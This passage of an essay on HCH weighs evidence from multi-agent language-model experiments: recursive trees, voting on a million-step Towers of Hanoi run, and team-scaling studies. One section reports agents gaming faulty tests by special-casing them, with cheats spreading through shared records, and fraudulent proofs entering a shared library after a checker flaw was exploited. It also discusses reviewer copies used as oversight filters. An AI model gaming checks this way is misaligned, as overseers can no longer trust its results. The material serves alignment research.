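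Shah thinks copies have further advantages over employees. A company that wants a thousand people to follow an elaborate procedure has to train all of them, while HCH only needs one person to be trained before copying. If learning the procedure takes a month, this reduces the total training time from about 83 person-years to one month. Shah also thinks the relay players could probably have done much better with a method agreed on beforehand. Wentworth accepted this more readily than Shah's other points, but added that if HCH depends on a trained method, proposals should include much more detail about it, and testing it on humans should be a high priority.

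Size is a weaker argument. Shah noted that if each agent can ask two questions, a hundred rounds of iterated amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2^100 agents. No human organization is close to that large, and such a group could use strategies no company has tried. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. They might improve again at some enormous size, he added, but the same could be said of anything. Shah largely agreed that size helps only if we already have reason to think adding copies makes the group better. He had mentioned size mainly to warn against relying too much on intuitions from small groups.

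One programmer in the discussion guessed from a handful of projects that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 people do as much as ten working separately. If the same pattern held for the tree of 1.1 billion copies, the tree would produce about 33,000 times as much as one person. But the projects had at most about 100 people, and the pattern may not hold for larger groups. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that people can usefully combine only a limited amount of research effort at any given time. His example is a robot factory, which no number of today's engineers could make twice as productive in ten minutes.

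Part of that limit doesn't apply to idealized HCH. Trammell's engineers have to wait for one test's results before designing the next, whereas a tree can have as many levels as it needs, and waiting uses none of a copy's time. The rest still applies, because the copies have to avoid repeating each other's work and fit their results together. Trammell expects this to be easier for identical AI systems than for people, but warns that identical systems also share biases. For example, he thinks Einstein and Bohr together may have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than 100 copies of Einstein would have. He adds that researchers have barely studied how much such limits change as coordination methods improve.

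Shah also counts on HCH being free of the rules that outsiders impose on large organizations and that small teams can often ignore. This seems right, though a company can have trouble dividing its work even without outside rules.

Shah and Wentworth do agree that a small group of copies of themselves would do much better than one working alone, though Shah assumes the group has had time to learn and adapt a procedure. They disagree about whether that advantage would survive in a huge tree whose members each do very little. Wentworth thinks it wouldn't, partly because he worries about persuasive messages. Shah accepts that these could become a major problem, but doesn't think real organizations show that they would make teams worthless.

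### Knowledge in one head

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubts huge trees for a more specific reason. He agrees that ten engineers can design a better device than any one of them could alone. In his experience, though, they do this by constantly explaining things to each other, until each understands much of what the others are doing. He doesn't think a company could replace them with 100 people who each spend a tenth as long on the project.

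Some arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose the design takes 1,000 hours of work, and each pair of engineers needs to talk for an hour. With ten engineers, each has 100 hours and spends nine of them talking. With a hundred engineers, each has ten hours but would need 99 to talk to everyone else.

Byrnes thinks the talking is necessary because any simple description of a part leaves out details that matter elsewhere. At his last job he worked on the algorithms, the lasers, the programmable chips and the customers' requirements, though he wasn't the best person for any of them. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to use a different algorithm, and sometimes a problem with a chip disappeared when someone realised the customer needed something slightly different. He could see such solutions because he had all the relevant facts in his head at once.

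The same thing could happen to the house-buyer. Suppose the best job in city B involves night shifts and the best house is next to a school. Anyone who knew both facts would see that the buyer would be trying to sleep while children played outside. But the copy who recommends the job may not mention the hours, and the copy who recommends the house may list the school as an advantage.

Idealized HCH can remedy this by checking every pair of facts, which no engineering firm could afford to do. If copies list 1,000 facts about the house and 1,000 about the job, a million more copies can each take one fact from each list and ask whether the two cause a problem together. Each copy understands what it is doing, and one will be looking at the night shifts and the school. The tree then has to sort through the false alarms, which it can do with more copies.

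This works well when a problem depends on two or three facts. If it depends on ten, with one fact from each of ten lists of 1,000, the copies would have to check 10^30 combinations, about as many as there are agents in Shah's bureaucracy. Somebody also has to think of putting each fact on a list. An experienced engineer notices the combination that matters without going through the others, because of years spent on similar projects. Byrnes's objection is much weaker if each copy has ten years, since a copy can then become that engineer. If each copy has only an hour, the objection is serious for any system that people could actually build, because such a system couldn't make up for the short turns with 10^30 checks.

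## Teams of identical AI agents: what they show about trees of copies

Byrnes's engineers and Ought's volunteers were all different people, but language models are easy to copy exactly, and researchers have arranged copies of them in chains, teams and trees. Some come close to the structure of HCH. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), for example, the setup is weak HCH with a model in place of the person. The model can hand a subproblem to a fresh run of itself, which sees only that subproblem and returns only an answer.

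The model makes a large difference, though. It doesn't imitate any particular human, and companies train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, which may teach them shortcuts that a careful person wouldn't take. A result may therefore come from the tree or only from the agents in it (models that work in steps and use tools, for instance to run code). One rough test is to swap the model and see whether the result changes.

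### A million steps with a ready-made plan

The most impressive result comes from the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone usually succeed with up to five or six disks and almost always fail with more.

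In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move of a 1,048,575-move task to separate copies of a small model, gpt-4.1-mini. Each copy saw the current position, the previous move and a fixed procedure, and returned the next move and the new position. Copies voted on each move until one answer was three votes ahead, and the system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. The system made every move without an error.

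If each copy is right with probability p, and all the wrong copies give the same answer, the right answer is first to lead by k votes with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p is 99.9%, a run with one copy per move would be error-free about once in 10^456 attempts, while requiring a lead of three votes would make 99.9% of runs error-free.

Voting only works if the copies' mistakes are mostly unrelated. When Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times. But in the full run, one move took 18 votes to settle, and in two of the wrong answers the copy had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end. If the copies were right only 40% of the time on just one of the million moves, the chance of an error-free run would fall to about 23%. The copies could outvote a mistake only because a model chooses its words partly at random, so identical copies don't always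 make the same mistake.

The result shows that the structure itself, a very long chain of short turns, doesn't have to break down the way Ought's 41-player relay did. But it depends on two conditions that the relay didn't meet. The notes contained everything the next copy needed, and each copy knew exactly what to do. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight, and say that they tested only execution. Their copies were much like the ones who run a Turing machine from a card of rules, whereas HCH also needs somebody to write the rules.

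### Tasks the copies had to divide

Meyerson and colleagues took a first step towards this with multiplication. Some copies proposed ways to split a problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each half, up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and 95% of the products of two six-digit numbers. But textbooks explain how to split a multiplication, so the copies only had to recall a method rather than find one.

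Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested a wider range of tasks. Their system keeps a long text outside the model, which writes code to look at parts of it and to call further models on those parts. This works much like Ought's pointers. In one task, the model had to list pairs of entries that fit a description, which meant considering nearly every pair in a long list. The table gives a score out of 100 that penalises both missing pairs and wrong ones:

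| | Stronger model (GPT-5) | Weaker model (Qwen3-Coder) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With code but no further calls | 43.9 | 17.3 |
| One level of calls | 58.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 65.5 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 76.0 | 21.1 |

Byrnes's night shifts and school pose a problem of this kind, and here a tree helped a lot. Code accounts for more than half of the gain, and there were only 20 questions, so small differences mean little. GPT-5 also passed its calls to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, so these weren't exact copies. Extra levels didn't help the weaker model, which often made errors in its code and repeated them in the calls below. The value of depth therefore depends on whether the agents can divide the work without adding too many mistakes.

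In another test, Zhang and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.2, on problems made of many connected parts. They compared the model alone with a recursive version that had to divide the problem itself, then gave the recursive version hints about how to divide it. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Subject | Alone | Divides the problem itself | Divides it with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
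| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| All | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

This is the best evidence so far on the difference between giving agents a way to divide a problem and leaving them to find one. In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse when it divided the problem without help than when it didn't divide it, but with hints it did better than the model alone. So the problems could be divided, and the model didn't find a good way to do it on its own. Wentworth would expect this, but it also supports Shah's view that a team needs a method agreed in advance. On a different task, Zhang and colleagues found that worked examples of dividing a problem helped even when they were unrelated to the task. The gains in chess and logic may come more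 from running code than from the calls, so they are weaker evidence about HCH.

### Teams with the same budget as one agent

A tree can also do better just because it does more work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, controlled for this by giving teams of up to four agents the same total budget as one agent. They tested nine models from three companies on six sets of tasks, with four kinds of team:

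- **Independent.** The agents never communicate, and the system puts their results together without comparing them.
- **Centralized.** One agent divides the work and combines the results, as in a tree with two levels.
- **Decentralized.** All the agents discuss the task with one another.
- **Hybrid.** One agent leads, but the others can also talk among themselves.

The best teams raised the average score on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. This work is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news and a third looks at operations. But on planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, single agents scored 56.8%, and the different kinds of team scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. Averaged over all the tasks, teams did about as well as single agents (0.3% worse).

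One Minecraft task was to make a wall, which takes a single agent three turns. A centralized team assigned one agent to find the recipe, another to check the materials, and a third to make the wall. The first two jobs were pointless, because looking up the recipe takes one turn and every agent could already see the materials. This waste would matter in a system that people could build, though not in idealized HCH. The pattern held across all three companies' models, which suggests that it comes from the task and the arrangement more than from any particular model.

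Kim and colleagues also found that coordination failures caused 17.2 times as much extra work in independent teams as in a single agent, compared with 4.4 times in centralized teams. The lower figure for centralized teams seems encouraging for trees, where a copy can check what it receives, though it measures wasted work rather than failed tasks. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as large a share of tasks as single agents did. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, this kind of waste no longer predicted how well they did.

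Larger studies of failure are relevant to the disagreement between Dai and Wentworth about shared aims. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks and found that teams often did hardly any better than single agents. In one breakdown of the causes, from the review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42% of the failures came from how people had set up the task or the team, such as unclear roles. Another 37% came from problems between agents, such as missing information and conflicting assumptions. The rest came from poor checking or from stopping at the wrong time.

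These agents had no promotions or budgets to compete over, so the 37% supports Wentworth's claim that coordination is hard even without conflicting interests. It doesn't show how hard coordination would be for copies of a thoughtful person, because the models of early 2025 often lost track of what they were doing even when they worked alone.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. Many of the failures began after the agents first saw one another's answers. The agents agreed too early, or dropped a correct answer that only a minority had given. Because the study covers only failed runs, it doesn't show how often discussion helps. Weak HCH is partly protected from these failures because copies who receive parallel questions never see each other's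 work, whereas in strong HCH they can.

### A cheat that spreads between agents

The best experiments on corruption come from Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, whose *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code required a wrong answer. The agent could honestly submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. It could also cheat by writing code that broke an explicit rule to pass the test, for instance by recognising the test and returning that wrong answer.

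Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code that showed whether each piece was accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents copied the idea of the cheat but wrote their own code each time. In another experiment, agents copied cheats by other agents (48 of 84) much more often than cheats by the experimenters (11 of 84). HCH might have a similar weakness if a copy finds its own way of expressing ideas especially convincing.

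Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, none of it marked as accepted, and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In the toy model of corruption, the threshold for a copy who reads six answers is about 17% per corrupt answer. The 44% isn't directly comparable with that threshold, because many of these agents had several cheating neighbours. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the amount of cheating depends heavily on the task.

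The agents also had a motive to cheat that copies in HCH would mostly lack, because no honest solution could pass the faulty test and their training may have rewarded passing tests. Results also varied widely between models. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two small open models, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, got a similar result by planting an approved cheat in a software project and running Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, but none removed it either. However, Vaid cites a study with a different set-up in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The 94% figure describes one model in one situation, so we can't use it as an estimate for a person.

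Vaid's findings about records, reviewers and notes are more useful for HCH, because they compare different arrangements of the same agent. In one experiment, another copy of gpt-5.6-luna reviewed each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. But when agents then saw these cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, 34% of the agents still cheated.

This is partly good news for Christiano's filter, in which copies of a person look for corruption in the work of other copies. A model that readily cheats as a worker caught almost every cheat as a reviewer, so identical agents don't have to share a blind spot if they have different jobs. The filter also hides rejected answers from the copies above. Vaid's system left rejected cheats visible to every agent, and Vaid suggests testing whether removing them would stop cheating from spreading. But the reviewer's job was easy because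 the rule was explicit and the violation was visible in the code. A reviewer would have no such rule for identifying a false argument about what an AI should value.

Fresh starts also seem to help, because the habit of cheating mostly didn't carry over to new copies. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Steiner worried that new copies lose a person's useful doubts in this way, but they may also lose some bad habits.

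Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better when they came before anyone had marked the cheat as accepted. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the cheat had already been marked as accepted.

Copies in strong HCH could share a memory, and shared memory can spread cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One of them found a flaw in the automatic checker. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. That checker was much less strict than the Lean checks on the Riemann proof.

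In such incidents, it is hard to separate the influence of other agents from an agent's existing inclination to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that adopted exploits from a message board. They probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because he chose which agents saw a cheat.

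### Two copies left to talk

Corruption in HCH could also look more like Steiner's very sad text, where nobody cheats but each reply strengthens the mood of the last one. Anthropic reported something similar in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's abilities and risks. When two copies of the model talked with no task, long conversations drifted towards consciousness and spiritual themes, and sometimes ended in apparent bliss or silence. Anthropic called this a "remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state" that nobody had intentionally trained (quoted in Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss*, 2025).

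The blog post *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, by Astral Codex Ten, attributes the drift to a slight bias that grows because each copy builds on what the other has written. If each reply makes a theme 10% stronger, the theme is about 17 times as strong after 30 replies. If each reply makes it 10% weaker, only 4% of its strength remains. In a tree with ten levels, an answer passes upward only nine times, so the same 10% strengthening would make a theme a little more than twice as strong.

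*Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises later tests in which two copies of the same Claude model talked to each other, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. The most common topic for Claude Opus 4 was consciousness, in about 35% of conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was performativity (about 46%), and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (about 50%). Drifting to a favourite theme may therefore be a general effect of connecting two copies, but the theme depends on which agent is copied, so copies of a person would presumably have their own.

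HCH should drift less than this. The two models had no question to answer, and each could read the whole conversation, while a copy in weak HCH gets one question and has to finish. Stopping earlier also matters. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* describes conversations that the models ended naturally, typically before any bliss or silence. The finding is most worrying for questions that add little new, such as asking a copy for a second opinion on a second opinion.

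### An experiment closer to HCH

None of these studies used a tree several levels deep, left the division to exact copies, and compared the result with one agent that did the same amount of work. An experiment could do all of this as follows:

1. **Questions.** Researchers choose 300 questions that one agent usually answers correctly with a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) but almost never with 6,400. The researchers know the answers, but the agents can't check them. Half of the questions depend on evidence scattered through a long document, as in Ought's film reviews. The other half need a method that people published after the model's training.
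2. **Tree.** Each copy may read and write 6,400 tokens and ask five questions. Four levels make 156 copies, which use about a million tokens. Every copy also gets a handbook on dividing questions, which the same model has developed through practice on other questions.
3. **Single agent.** One agent gets the same handbook, the same total number of tokens and a file for its own notes.
4. **Size.** The researchers repeat the comparison with five and six levels, or 781 and 3,906 copies. The single agent's budget rises to match, to about 5 million and 25 million tokens.
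5. **Supplied division.** The tree answers each question twice, once without help and once with an outline from someone who has already solved it.
6. **Corruption.** In separate runs, the researchers replace one of the five answers that a copy reads with a persuasive false message, and record whether the copy passes it on. They then give its answer to a fresh copy, and so on for ten rounds. They also put the same message in the single agent's notes.

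With five questions per copy, the toy model's threshold is 20%. A thousand trials would measure a rate near 20% to within about 2.5 percentage points.

The two sides should expect different results:

| Measurement | Hopeful about HCH | Doubtful about HCH |
|---|---|---|
| Four levels, equal effort | Tree somewhat worse than the single agent | Tree much worse |
| Six levels | Tree about as good as the single agent with a million tokens | Tree hardly better than with four levels |
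| Supplied division | Helps little, because the handbook is enough | Helps a lot, or the tree fails even with it |
| Questions that need a new method | A larger tree solves more of them | The tree fails at any size |
| False message | Fewer than 20% pass it on, and it weakens over the rounds | More than 20% pass it on, or it becomes more persuasive |

The second row matters more than the first for idealized HCH, since Shah could accept a tree that wastes most of its effort if it keeps improving as it grows. The third row would separate two kinds of doubt. If the tree succeeds only with an outline, the hard part is dividing the problem well, as Wentworth argues, and a better handbook might help. If it fails even with an outline, the turns are probably too short for the ideas involved, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect. Rerunning the four-level tree with 64,000 tokens per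 copy, and with the single agent's budget also raised tenfold, would directly test whether the turns are too short.

The researchers should repeat the whole experiment with a second model, ideally one trained only to predict human writing and never rewarded for finishing tasks. If the two models differ as much on the false message as gpt-5.6-luna and Claude Opus 5.5 did on cheating, neither rate will be much evidence of what a person would do. But this part of the experiment doesn't need copies or a tree, so researchers could give a careful, well-trained volunteer five answers, one of them false and persuasive, and see what the volunteer writes.
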